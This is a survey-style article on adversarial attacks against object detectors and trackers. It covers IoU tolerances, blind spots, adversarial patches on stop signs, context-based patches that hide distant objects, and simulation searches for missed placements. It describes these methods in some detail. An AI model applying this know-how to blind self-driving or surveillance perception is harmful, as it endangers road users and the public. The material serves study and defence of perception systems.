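# How adversaries exploit blind spots and position tolerance in object detectors

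## What a detection pipeline is and where it tolerates displacement

An object detector takes a camera image, or the cloud of points from a laser scanner, and returns a list of the objects it finds. Each entry has a label such as "person" or "car", a confidence score and a bounding box around the object, which is a rectangle in an image and a cuboid in three dimensions. In cars, surveillance systems and robots, further software usually filters this list, links detections of the same object across frames and uses the result to brake, count or raise an alarm. The detector and these later stages together form a detection pipeline.

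Detection pipelines have two weaknesses that an adversary can exploit. Detectors repeatedly miss some objects under conditions that an outsider can identify, and the software that uses their output treats small displacements as harmless. An adversary who finds either weakness can place or move an object to try to make the pipeline fail. How well this works depends on the stage at which a displacement starts to matter.

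### One pedestrian on her way through the pipeline

A pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of a car whose camera delivers 30 images a second. For each image, the detector typically returns several nearly identical boxes around her, with different scores, plus some weak responses to the background.

A confidence threshold removes the weak responses. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016) describes SORT, a deliberately simple tracker that receives only person detections with a probability above 50%. Such a cutoff also discards correct boxes, because a half-hidden pedestrian tends to get a low score. *ByteTrack* (2021) sets its threshold at 0.6 but keeps the boxes below it for a second round of matching, where they can continue an existing track but cannot start a new one.

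The pipeline then removes surplus boxes around the same person, usually by non-maximum suppression. *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of the detector of that name, describes this step as keeping the box with the highest score and setting to zero the score of any other box whose overlap with it reaches a threshold. Most convolutional detectors still need this step, according to Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, but their own model also has an output path that learns to give one box per object and so doesn't need it.

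Association determines whether the one remaining box belongs to a pedestrian the pipeline is already tracking. SORT predicts where each known object should be in the new frame, assuming it keeps its velocity. It compares every prediction with every detection, picks the set of pairs with the highest total overlap, and rejects any pair whose overlap is below a minimum. An unmatched box may be a new object, so the tracker starts a provisional track for it.

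*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes two counters that control when a track starts and ends. The hit count is the number of frames in which an object must be detected before it gets a track, and the reserved age is the number of frames for which a track survives without any detection. The paper cites recommended values of 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second. At those settings, the pedestrian must be detected for a fifth of a second before the car's planning software receives her track, which then lasts for two seconds after the last detection. Settings vary between trackers, with SORT dropping a lost track after one frame and ByteTrack after 30. Once the planner has her track, it predicts her path and decides whether to brake.

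### How far a box can move before its overlap fails

Duplicate removal and association commonly measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Suppose two boxes have the same width w and height h, and one lies a distance d to the side of the other, with d smaller than w. They share a strip of area (w − d)h. The total area is the sum of both boxes less that strip, which the sum counts twice: 2wh − (w − d)h = (w + d)h. The height cancels, which leaves

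IoU = (w − d)/(w + d).

If a stage demands an IoU of at least t, the largest sideways shift it accepts follows by solving for d:

d = w(1 − t)/(1 + t).

| IoU demanded (t) | Largest shift | For a 20-pixel box | For a 200-pixel box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67w | 13 pixels | 133 pixels |
| 0.3 | 0.54w | 11 pixels | 108 pixels |
| 0.5 | 0.33w | 7 pixels | 67 pixels |
| 0.7 | 0.18w | 4 pixels | 35 pixels |

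The tolerated shift is a fraction of the object's width, so the same number of pixels matters far more for a small object. A sideways shift of 10 pixels reduces the IoU to 10/30, or 0.33, for a box 20 pixels wide, but only to 190/210, or 0.90, for a box 200 pixels wide. At a threshold of 0.5, the shifted box would still match a nearby lorry but not a distant pedestrian.

A purely sideways shift between equal boxes is also the mildest case. If the 20-pixel box is square and moves 10 pixels down as well as 10 across, its IoU drops to 100/700, or 0.14. Errors in size lower IoU even without displacement. *Rethinking Intersection Over Union for Small Object Detection in Few-Shot Regime* (2023) points out that when the sizes of two boxes differ by a ratio r, their IoU peaks at 1/r². A perfectly centred box that is 20% too wide and 20% too tall has an IoU of 0.69, which fails a threshold of 0.7.

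Position tolerance can cause duplicate removal to discard a real object. With an overlap threshold of 0.5, if two people's boxes are the same size and offset sideways by less than a third of their width, the detector treats them as one person and removes the box with the lower score.

### Three meanings of tolerance

"Tolerance to displacement" can mean a property of the network, of the benchmark that scores its boxes, or of the software that receives them, so two papers that report the effect of a one-pixel shift may have measured different things.

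*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) distinguishes two ideals for how a network's output should respond when an object moves within the image. A function is shift-invariant if shifting the input leaves the output unchanged, and shift-equivariant if it shifts the output by the same amount. Invariance suits a classifier that only has to output "dog", but a detector needs equivariance because its box has to move with the dog while the label and score stay the same.

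Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, measured how much shifts of at most one pixel change the accuracy of three detectors of the time. They embedded each photograph in a black frame at four positions at most one pixel apart, so that no part of the picture was lost. For every image, they found the position that helped the detector most and the one that hurt it most. They scored the detectors by average precision, the standard measure out of 100 for finding objects without raising false alarms, and counted boxes as correct from an IoU of 0.5. Between the best and the worst choice of positions, the score differed by 5.1 points for RetinaNet, 6.4 for Faster R-CNN and 8.1 for CenterNet. The ordinary score lies roughly midway between these extremes, so a random one-pixel shift lowers the score by much less than these gaps on average, though an adversary would choose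 the position deliberately.

The benchmark's tolerance is the minimum overlap at which a predicted box counts as correct. Under the convention described in *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021), a detection is a true positive if its label is right and its IoU with the true box exceeds a threshold. Any other predicted box is a false positive, and an object without a true positive is a false negative, or miss. The PASCAL VOC benchmark uses a threshold of 0.5. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) makes the threshold depend on the dimensions of the true box, because its images contain very small objects such as nails and ping-pong balls.

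In *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, Borji (2022) tested this kind of tolerance by shifting the boxes predicted by one detector, Mask R-CNN, a single pixel in random directions while leaving the images unchanged. Average precision over a range of thresholds fell by 8.4%, and the loss was 23.1% on small objects and 1.4% on large ones. At the lenient threshold of 0.5, it fell by only 1.5%. Manfredi and Wang used the same threshold, so boxes that land a pixel off can hardly explain their gaps of 5 to 8 points. More probably, detections vanished or changed their label or score when the image moved, and their published examples show such changes.

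Engineers set how much displacement the later stages accept, and the limits are often wide. ByteTrack rejects a match only when the IoU is below 0.2, so a box of constant size can jump sideways by up to two thirds of its width and still match. A pedestrian tracker in *Deep Similarity Metric Learning for Real-Time Pedestrian Tracking* (2018) requires an IoU above 0.3. Published descriptions of these thresholds are not always reliable. *Multi-resolution Rescored ByteTrack for Video Object Detection on Ultra-low-power Embedded Systems* (2024) also uses 0.3 and attributes the value to the original ByteTrack paper, which states 0.2.

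Some trackers do not use a fixed overlap. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (2017) limits the distance between prediction and detection, measured in units of the tracker's uncertainty. The square of this distance may not exceed 9.4877, so the displacement allowed in pixels grows with the uncertainty. If only the horizontal position is off, and is independent of the other measurements, the limit is about 3.1 standard deviations. That is 6 pixels when the standard deviation is 2 pixels, and 31 pixels when it is 10.

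A benchmark can reject a box that a tracker accepts. Displacing a box by 0.4 of its width reduces its IoU with the original to 0.43. PASCAL VOC counts this as a miss and a false alarm, but a tracker with a minimum IoU of 0.3 continues the track. The tracker compares each detection with a prediction just updated from the previous match, so the threshold limits each step but not the total displacement. Attacks on trackers have exploited this since 2019. A change-detection stage, such as an alarm that ignores movements below a set distance, has the same weakness if it keeps resetting its reference to the latest position.

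### Why designers leave room for displacement

Designers allow this slack deliberately because a tracker's prediction is a guess about motion. Bewley and colleagues themselves call constant velocity a poor predictor of how people move. If a pedestrian 20 pixels wide speeds up and lands 12 pixels from her predicted place, the IoU is 8/32, or 0.25. A minimum IoU of 0.2 keeps her track, whereas a minimum of 0.3 breaks it, and the tracker puts her through probation again as a new object.

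*ByteTraX* (O'Shea-Wheller, 2026) took this reasoning further and cut the required overlap to a minimum, because motion predictions are often inaccurate. In videos where objects enter and leave the picture, the mean number of identity switches, where the tracker gives the same object a new identity, fell from 91 with ByteTrack to 58. The looser overlap cannot be credited with the whole drop, since *ByteTraX* also stopped treating high-scoring and low-scoring boxes separately. On deep-sea footage, the number of switches did not fall (37 before, 38 after). Still, the direction of the result explains why a defender cannot simply tighten every threshold, which would break tracks and lose objects in ordinary use.

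The boxes that detectors learn from are also imprecise. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) counts 1,120 misaligned boxes in the training part of PASCAL VOC, along with 1,835 objects that have no box and only 29 wrong labels. *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017) reports that when annotators redrew boxes for the same benchmark using a different method, 94% of the new boxes overlapped the old ones with an IoU above 0.7. The researchers then inspected 100 of the pairs with an IoU between 0.3 and 0.7 and could not decide which box was better in 56 of them. A pipeline that required closer agreement than careful annotators reach would reject many good detections.

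### Blind spots, and what an adversary wants from them

Every detector misses objects, and a single miss usually does no harm because the track bridges the gap. What matters is how the misses are distributed. Imagine a detector that finds pedestrians 90% of the time. If its misses fall at random and independently, the chance of missing the same person in six successive frames is one in a million. If the missing 10% are instead all the pedestrians in one part of the image, the detector misses them in every frame for as long as they stay there. A benchmark gives both detectors the same recall, the share of real objects found. (Real misses lie somewhere in between, since successive frames look alike.)

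The second pattern is a blind spot, a set of identifiable conditions under which a detector fails repeatedly. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) separates the two patterns for models that detect internal ocean waves in satellite radar images. These models are classifiers and draw no boxes, but the same method applies to object detectors. At a recall of 0.80, the model missed 173 scenes that contained waves. Every family of models missed the same 34 of these scenes, and that number stayed flat between recalls of 0.70 and 0.85. The others were the kind of miss that another processing run tends to recover.

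Whether a detector finds an object can depend on the object's size. Jocher and colleagues explain that under a common training method, an object smaller than the spacing of the detector's output grid may have no grid point inside its box. The object then contributes nothing to training, so the detector may not learn to find the smallest objects unless the designer intervenes, as Jocher's team did in YOLO26. Detection can also depend on position. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) inserted computer-generated objects at random points on the road in street photographs and mapped where detectors missed them. The misses formed clusters, even when the object was always a robot. Their paper, *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, defines a blind spot as a region where the model "consistently overlooks objects". Blind spots were in different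 places in different scenes and models, so an adversary who finds one still has to look for the others.

An adversary may want a detector to miss an object, report one that isn't there, or report one in the wrong place. Xiang and Mittal regard hiding an object as the most fundamental of these attacks, since a car that detects an obstacle but mislabels it can still stop. A false obstacle can force an emergency stop on an empty road. Displacement is subtler. Jia and colleagues used an adversarial patch, a printed or digital pattern optimised to mislead the model, to erase a car's true box and supply a similar one slightly to the side. An adversarially placed object needs no such pattern if its position alone makes the detector fail.

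How the adversary searches depends on her access to the detector. With white-box access, she knows the network's structure and weights, and can compute gradients to find how each small change to the input would alter the output. With black-box access, she can only submit inputs and observe results. Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020), in *SADA*, used black-box access to search simulated scenes for the whole distribution of conditions that defeat a model, rather than for single failing images. Blind spots suit this kind of search because, unlike random errors, they recur when the adversary tries again, so she can map them by trial without learning why the detector fails there.

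## The first dispute over whether placed objects can fool detectors, 2017 to 2019

By mid-2017, researchers knew that small, calculated changes to a photograph could make a neural network mislabel it, and that some altered photographs still fooled the network when printed. But an attack on a working detection pipeline has to succeed in many frames, and nobody had shown that a physical object could do this. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, doubted that such changes threatened cars. A car's camera views a road sign from many distances and angles, and they expected a pattern computed for one view to fail in the others.

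To test this, they photographed stop signs from a car. With white-box access to YOLO, a fast and popular detector, they used three methods to compute changes that made it miss the signs. They then printed 100 cropped signs and their altered versions on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances.

| Printed sign | Detected from 0.5 m | Detected from 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
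| One large step (fast sign) | 57% | 29% |
| Many small steps (iterative) | 29% | 27% |
| Search for a small change (L-BFGS) | 34% | 33% |

From half a metre, the iterative pattern more than halved the detection rate. From 1.5 metres it made no difference, and Lu and colleagues attributed this to the camera no longer resolving the pattern's fine detail. The result at 1.5 metres is weak evidence, because YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at that distance, so the patterns had few detections to suppress. Coarser patterns, which the team computed against a traffic-sign classifier, could even work better from further away. One of them cut YOLO's detection rate from 67% to 47% at half a metre and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres, although this part of the test used only 30 signs.

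They also fixed printed signs over a real one and drove towards it. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames but labelled it correctly in the rest. They argued that a simple majority vote over recent frames would therefore protect the car. If a pattern works only between 20 and 15 metres, and the car approaches at 10 metres a second, the sign disappears for half a second, or 15 frames at 30 frames a second. A tracker that keeps lost objects for 60 frames would still have the sign when the detector finds it again.

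None of the three methods accounted for changes in distance, however. The team also conceded that its attack on YOLO was not ideal, because it disturbed all of the detector's outputs when only the stop-sign score mattered. The experiment showed that patterns made for one view fail when the view changes, but it did not settle whether someone could make a pattern that works for many views.

### Why fooling a classifier was not enough

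Evtimov and colleagues had by then used posters or stickers to make stop signs that a classifier mislabelled from a range of distances and angles. A classifier labels an image without drawing boxes around objects. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same images and videos. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then labels each region. Both models detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

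Lu and colleagues traced the difference to cropping. Evtimov's team had cut each sign out of its photograph before the classifier labelled it, so the pattern probably always sat in the same place in the crop. A detector has to find its own box, and its boxes are often slightly off, which makes the attack harder. If a box barely reaches an IoU of 0.5, the pattern may be a third of a sign's width away from where the attacker expected it in the region the detector labels.

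They claimed only that nobody had yet built a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

### Patterns that survive a change of view

That changed within two months, partly through their own work. In December, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, presented stickers optimised over many simulated viewing conditions, including different positions of the sign in the scene. In their video, YOLOv2 detected the sign only when the camera was close, probably too late for a car to brake safely. The stickers, developed on YOLO, also fooled Faster R-CNN in many frames. Success on a model other than the original target is called transfer. The note gave no rates, but the full paper, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), reports that YOLOv2 missed the sign outdoors in 72.5% of frames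 with a full poster and 63.5% with stickers.

Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), who were more sceptical of such attacks, reached a similar result in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They filmed 22 approaches to real stop signs and computed a single pattern that lowered the sign's average score across frames from many of these videos. They made three versions of the pattern, the third much more extreme than the others. Faster R-CNN had found the original sign in every test frame, so the middle column of this table shows an almost complete loss of detections. The printed versions were much less effective.

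| Pattern | Detected when inserted digitally | Detected when printed | Real sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 110 | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Second | 10 of 110 | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Third, most extreme | 1 of 40 | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

Only the third pattern clearly worked when printed. The comparison probably understates how well all three patterns worked, because the real sign was 20 inches across, the printed signs were 30, and both detectors find large signs more easily. Results also varied with the background. Faster R-CNN found a bright print of the third pattern in 1 of 35 frames in front of trees, but found a dark print against the sky in 26 of 27 close-up frames.

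Patterns confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed, unlike the stickers reported the same month. The two teams attacked different detectors with different methods, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Lu and colleagues also tried halving the image's resolution and then restoring its size, a simple way to remove fine patterns. This restored detection of all ten signs that carried a small change computed for a single image, but only 8 of 110 with the first many-view pattern.

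The argument from changing views was therefore wrong to rule out attacks, though changing views do make them harder. A pattern that works from many distances has to be large, and people can see it. *ShapeShifter* (2018), another physical attack on Faster R-CNN, calls its changes overt and says a human would probably notice them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) objects that anyone willing to alter a sign so visibly could more easily put a bag over it or knock it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the designers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. The objection is strong for stop signs but weaker where the adversary leaves the target untouched and places something ordinary elsewhere in the scene.

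### An elephant in a living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an object out of one photograph along its outline, pasted it into another, and ran a detector on the result. Then they moved the object and repeated the test. They did not compute a pattern to fool the detector. The photographs came from COCO, a benchmark of everyday scenes with 80 types of object, on which all the detectors had been trained. The main tests used two versions of Faster R-CNN, two of the closely related Mask R-CNN, and one of SSD, a faster but less accurate design. The five detectors' average precision on COCO ranged from 21 to 43.

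In the title example, the researchers pasted an elephant into an image of a living room and ran the strongest of the five detectors on it. The detector missed the elephant in several positions and labeled it a chair in one. Depending on where the elephant was, the detector also missed a cup or a book, or relabeled a chair as a couch. Some of these changes affected objects that the elephant did not overlap.

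An elephant is unusual in a living room, so the researchers also tested random pairings of photographs and objects. They moved each object in steps of 10 pixels, which gave about a thousand test images for a typical pair. When they added a keyboard to a picture of hot dogs on a table, the same detector found the keyboard but labelled a partly covered hot dog as a sandwich and a doughnut. With the keyboard in another position, it labelled a hot dog as a teddy bear. Copying an object within its own photograph had similar effects, and the foot of a copied cow was labelled as a remote control when it was near a television. The researchers also uploaded a couple of images to Google's Vision service, which read the text on a sign as "dog bi" or "La Cop" depending on the position of a keyboard far from the sign.

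To estimate how common the side effects are, they moved an object through each of 29 photographs in steps of 5 pixels. For every position, they paired the original boxes with new boxes of the same label, added up the IoUs of the pairs and divided by the number of boxes in the longer list, not counting the inserted object's box. The score is 1 if nothing changes. If one of four objects disappears and the other three boxes stay exactly where they were, the score is 3/4.

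The score fell below 0.5 at 20.6% of positions. Much of this was ordinary obstruction, and the share dropped to 4.5% when only positions where the inserted object covered none of the original boxes were counted. But the score can stay above 0.5 when the detector loses one object in four. With a threshold of 0.95, which registers that loss and modest shifts of the boxes, the share without overlap was 9%.

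The score deliberately excludes the inserted elephant, so these figures do not show how often the detectors missed it, which is what an adversary who wants to hide an object would need to know. The published pictures cannot be used to estimate that rate either, because the researchers ranked their images by how many new labels appeared and showed striking cases. They also tested only still composites. A real object in a real room has no cut edges, and a tracker might keep following an object that the detector misses only in one exact position.

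### What the elephant may have disturbed

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several causes. The inserted object may partly cover others, its cut edges may look unlike anything in the training images, and the combination of objects may be missing from those images too. The way the network reduces resolution may also make it respond unevenly to small shifts. Removing duplicate boxes can then spread a local change further. Suppose the detector normally discards box B because it overlaps the higher-scoring box A. If the elephant covers the object in A and the detector no longer produces that box, it keeps B, which may in turn suppress another box further away.

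"The Elephant in the Room" suggests that one cause, feature interference, is probably the root of most of the others. A detector labels a box using features computed over the whole image. The rectangular box contains background as well as the object, and each feature also draws on pixels outside the box. The paper illustrates this with a partly hidden cat that another detector, YOLOv3, labelled a zebra. Blanking everything outside the box left the label unchanged. When the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat were also blanked, the label became "cat". Random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog", although the cat's own pixels were the same. This single case shows that interference occurs, but not how much of the elephant's effect comes from it.

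### Hiding an object without touching it

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, turned this interference into an attack. They fixed an adversarial patch in the top left corner of each image, covering less than 6% of the area, and used only images in which the patch touched no object of the type they wanted to hide. For each type, they optimised one patch on half the images and tested it on the other half. The average precision of YOLOv2 fell from 76.85 to 56.24 overall and from 79.25 to 29.66 for aeroplanes, but barely changed for dining tables.

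A toy calculation shows how a patch can hide a person without covering her. Suppose the detector adds up evidence for "person" at one location and converts the sum x into a score by the usual formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The person contributes 2.0 and the street around her 0.5, so the sum is 2.5 and the score is 0.92. If a patch in the corner of the image changes the contribution of the surroundings to −3.0, the sum drops to −1.0 and the score to 0.27. The person looks the same, but her box no longer passes a threshold of 0.5. A real network doesn't simply add separate contributions, but its output for one location can depend on pixels from the whole image.

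Saha and colleagues checked this explanation by rebuilding YOLOv2 so that its later layers no longer combined neighbouring positions, which shrank the area of the image that each output draws on. The patch then had no effect (accuracy was 59.55 before the attack and 59.57 after). But the rebuilt detector was 17 points less accurate on ordinary images, so context also helps detection. A less drastic defence, which penalised YOLOv2 during training for relying on anything outside an object's box, kept accuracy on ordinary images at 76.09 and raised accuracy under attack to 64.84.

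Control tests by Saha and colleagues show that, on average, unoptimised foreign content in the corner of an image hardly affects the detection of objects elsewhere. In a variant with a separate optimised patch for each image, accuracy fell from 76.04 to 55.42. With a white square in the same corner it was 76.33, with random noise 76.20, and with picture content from outside the scene 75.93. Rosenfeld and colleagues found effects like the elephant's by trying many positions, whereas Saha and colleagues kept the position fixed and optimised the pattern.

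Such a patch looks like coloured noise, so a defender might hope to recognise it. The team trained a separate network to tell images with a patch from clean ones, and it identified 98.27% of the attacked images when the patches were not designed to evade it. The team then acted as an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and optimises against it, and made new patches to fool both networks. The recognition rate fell to 5.54%, and YOLOv2's accuracy under attack was 57.66, almost as low as before. Blurring raised accuracy under attack from 56.24 to 71.53, but it fell to 53.25 when the team optimised patches to account for the blur.

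### Attacks that conceal their target

A patch that works at a distance from its target also makes it harder to tell what the attacker wanted. Li and Shafto (2024), in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, imagine someone who sticks a pattern on a bench, makes a self-driving car miss a stop sign, and afterwards calls the pattern art. They tested the technical part of this scenario on COCO images, digitally and with white-box access. In each image they randomly picked two objects that did not overlap and altered the pixels of one to make the detector miss or mislabel the other. They tested 4,000 images for each combination of attack, detector and number of optimisation steps.

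The attack succeeded at least sometimes against all five detectors, but its success rate varied widely. The regression tables in the appendix to *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* imply that the odds of making an object vanish were about a tenth as high against Faster R-CNN as against YOLOv3. By that ratio, a success rate of 40% on YOLOv3 would correspond to about 6% on Faster R-CNN. RetinaNet, which like YOLOv3 finds and labels objects in a single stage, resisted about as well as the two-stage detectors, so the number of stages cannot fully explain the variation.

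Success rose when the target had a low confidence score, when the altered object was large, and when the two were close together. An attacker can choose cases that meet all three conditions, and in those cases attacks that made the target vanish or change its label succeeded more than 90% of the time on YOLOv3 and more than 70% on SSD. On the other three detectors, an untargeted attack, which tries to disturb every detection in the image, succeeded more than 60% of the time. These rates depend on altered objects whose boxes exceed a quarter of the image size, which makes the attacks conspicuous. Altering a real object helps disguise the attack, but in most cases it worked less well than altering an arbitrary region of similar size and distance. Li and Shafto did not test attackers without access to the detector, and they did not print any of the altered objects.

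### Context in the detectors of 2026

The detectors in these attacks date from 2019 or earlier. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) measured how much newer detectors depend on context, though without an adversary. It tested three recent detectors (RF-DETR, D-FINE and a version of YOLO26) and two older ones (Deformable DETR and Faster R-CNN). One experiment, similar to the 2018 tests with copied objects, moved a single object within its own photograph and filled the hole with generated background. Average precision on the moved objects was 94% of its original level overall, and ranged from 89% to 102% for individual detectors.

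Changing the background did far more damage. When the researchers replaced everything around a single object with a natural scene that contained no detectable objects, the number of missed objects rose by 90% for Deformable DETR, 159% for YOLO26 and 227% for Faster R-CNN. YOLO26 still kept 93% of its average precision, perhaps because its false alarms fell by almost half, so the usual benchmark score would not have shown most of the problem. Zlotnikov and colleagues found the same pattern in unaltered photographs, so the pasting alone is unlikely to have caused it.

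Their analysis suggests that the detectors often produced no usable box for the missed objects, rather than a box with a low score. If so, a tracker such as ByteTrack, which also tries to match low-scoring boxes to existing tracks, would have no box to match in those cases.

Nearby objects also still affect detection. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) sorted COCO photographs by whether an object appeared beside its usual neighbours, such as a dog with a frisbee, or unusual ones, such as a dog with a spoon. Every family of models they tested scored lower with unusual neighbours, by between 5.4 points for a specialised detector and 11.0 points for a model that matches images to text. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear, and more training data did not reduce it.

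Neither study used backgrounds, neighbours or positions chosen to defeat a particular detector, so their averages describe what happens without an adversary. A detector that keeps 94% of its precision when objects move may still miss an object completely in a few positions, and an adversary who can try many positions needs to find only one.

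## Searching simulated scenes for placements that a detector misses, from 2017

Finding a position that a detector misses is slow by hand. Rosenfeld and colleagues needed about a thousand images to move one object across one photograph, and a search that also varies distance, angle and light soon needs millions. From 2017, researchers used programs that compose a scene, run the detector on it and use the result to choose the next scene. Engineers use such programs to test detectors, and an adversary who can query a detector can run the same search.

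### The loop and its first map of a road

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, describe the search as a loop. The program chooses a placement, renders an image of it, runs the detector on the image, and stores the placement and image with the detector's output. It repeats these steps until it has found a failure, reached its limit on the number of images, or covered the possible placements densely enough.

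The loop is practical because it searches over scene settings, from which the renderer produces the pixels. An image of 1242 × 375 pixels contains about 1.4 million colour values, and most combinations of them look like noise. In their main example, Dreossi and colleagues described each image by three numbers between 0 and 1, for the car's position across the road, its distance from the camera and the contrast of the picture. The renderer makes the car smaller and moves it towards the vanishing point as the distance grows, so every combination of the three numbers gives a picture of a car on a road.

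For a demonstration, they rendered 1,000 images of a Honda Civic on a country road and ran two detectors on them: SqueezeDet, built for driving, and Yolo, a general-purpose detector. For each image they recorded the detector's confidence and the IoU between its box and the true one, which they knew exactly because they had rendered the scene. They then plotted both values over a picture of the road. SqueezeDet scored well almost everywhere but had a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road towards the right. Yolo was less confident and less accurate for more distant cars, and it had a blind area on the far left.

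The paper gives no miss rates for these areas and limits its findings to this one car and background. The areas look like blind spots because neighbouring placements failed together, which is much stronger evidence than a single failed image would have been.

### How many misses make a blind spot

Suppose a program divides a road into 100 placements, and the detector misses 5% of cars at every placement, so there are no blind spots. If the program renders each placement once, it will still record about five misses, and each could be mistaken for a blind spot.

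The remedy is to render each placement many times, keeping the position fixed while the car model, colour and light vary. With 20 renders, a placement has one miss on average. If the renders are independent, the chance of six or more misses in one placement follows from the binomial distribution:

P(6 or more) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 20, which is about 0.0003.

| Misses in 20 renders | Chance for one placement | Expected among 100 placements |
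|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.075 | 7.5 |
| 4 or more | 0.016 | 1.6 |
| 5 or more | 0.0026 | 0.26 |
| 6 or more | 0.0003 | 0.03 |

A placement with four misses therefore means little, because one or two such placements should turn up by luck. A placement with six is worth investigating, but the threshold depends on the size of the search. Among 10,000 placements, about three would reach six misses by chance. A simple check is to render each suspicious placement another 20 times. If the earlier misses were due to chance, the count will usually fall to about one, whereas the detector will keep missing the object in a real blind spot.

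A limit of six misses also excludes many mild blind spots. A placement where the detector misses 50% of the cars has a 98% chance of reaching six misses. The chance falls to 58% if the detector misses 30% of the cars, and to 20% if it misses 20%.

The calculation fails if the renders are not independent. Twenty renders of the same car model share that model's oddities, so they may provide little more evidence than one.

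### Choosing where to look next

The simplest search tests every point on a regular grid, which is inefficient. A grid with ten values for each of three settings needs 1,000 images but tests only ten positions across the road. Dreossi and colleagues instead used a Halton sequence, a rule that spreads points evenly through a space without lining them up in rows. To measure evenness, they compare the share of points inside any box drawn in the space with the share of the volume the box fills. If a box fills 10% of the space but holds only 4% of the points, the difference is 0.06, and a good sequence keeps the largest such difference small. This leaves no large region untested, but the program tests regions where the detector works perfectly as densely as regions where it fails.

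Testing in two rounds takes far fewer images. In the example with 100 placements, rendering each one 20 times takes 2,000 images. A program could instead start by rendering each placement five times, for 500 images, and continue only where the detector misses the car at least twice. On average 2.3 placements would pass this first round by chance, so rendering each of them 20 more times adds only about 45 images. However, about a fifth of the placements where the detector misses half the cars would show fewer than two misses in five renders, so the program would drop them.

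A learned search goes further and chooses every new placement in the light of all earlier results. Dreossi and colleagues proposed a Gaussian process for this, a statistical model that predicts the detector's score at a placement nobody has rendered yet and also gives the uncertainty of its prediction. If μ is the predicted score, σ the uncertainty and k a constant, the program next renders the placement with the lowest value of

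μ − kσ.

With k = 2, suppose the model predicts a score of 0.60 at placement A with an uncertainty of 0.05, which gives 0.60 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.50. At placement B it predicts 0.70 with an uncertainty of 0.20, which gives 0.30. The program renders B first, although A has the lower prediction, because B's actual score could be much lower than predicted. Rendering B reduces the uncertainty there, and A may be next. Dreossi and colleagues did not report how many images this method saves, since their demonstration used the Halton sequence.

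Hamdi and colleagues compared search methods, using YOLOv3 as the detector. Their renderer put one of 100 three-dimensional models, from 12 types of object, in the middle of an urban scene. Eight settings controlled the image, including the camera's distance and angle, the direction of the light and the object's colour. Testing every combination of ten values per setting would require 100 million images.

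They rendered 20,000 random images of each type of object and kept the 100 in which the detector gave the correct label the lowest score. They then used those 100 to train a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The first network proposes combinations of settings, and the second learns to distinguish them from the 100 known failures. In a refinement called boosting, the program adds the proposals to the pool from which it picks failures for another round of training. After training, the first network proposed 250 new combinations for each type. They counted a proposal as successful if the detector gave the correct label a score of at most 0.3.

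Hamdi and colleagues ran the same comparison on a simulated self-driving car. They varied only three settings, two for the camera's mounting and one for the weather, and counted a trial as a success if the car failed its driving task.

| How the program chose the settings | Object detector, 8 settings | Car on a straight road, 3 settings |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 45.7% | 8% |
| Gaussian process fitted to the random images | 45.3% | 100% |
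| Step-by-step search for the lowest score | 56.1% | not run |
| Generative adversarial network with boosting | 80.5% | 100% |

The Gaussian process found failures every time with three settings but did no better than chance with eight, so a learned search can stop helping when the search space grows. The adversarial network did help, but its lead over the step-by-step search is hard to interpret, because that search ran for 10,000 steps while the network used at least 20,000 images of each type. Small differences in the detector column mean little, because randomly chosen settings produced a failure rate of 45.7% in the table but 37.1% in the 240,000 images rendered for training.

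A network could also score 100% by proposing the same failing scene 250 times, which would reveal only one weakness. Hamdi and colleagues therefore checked that the proposals differed from each other and from the failures used in training. Most types of object were hard for YOLOv3 to detect when the camera looked down on them from the front or rear.

Their search found bad viewpoints and could not find bad positions in the image, because the camera always pointed at the object.

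### Adding an object and watching the others

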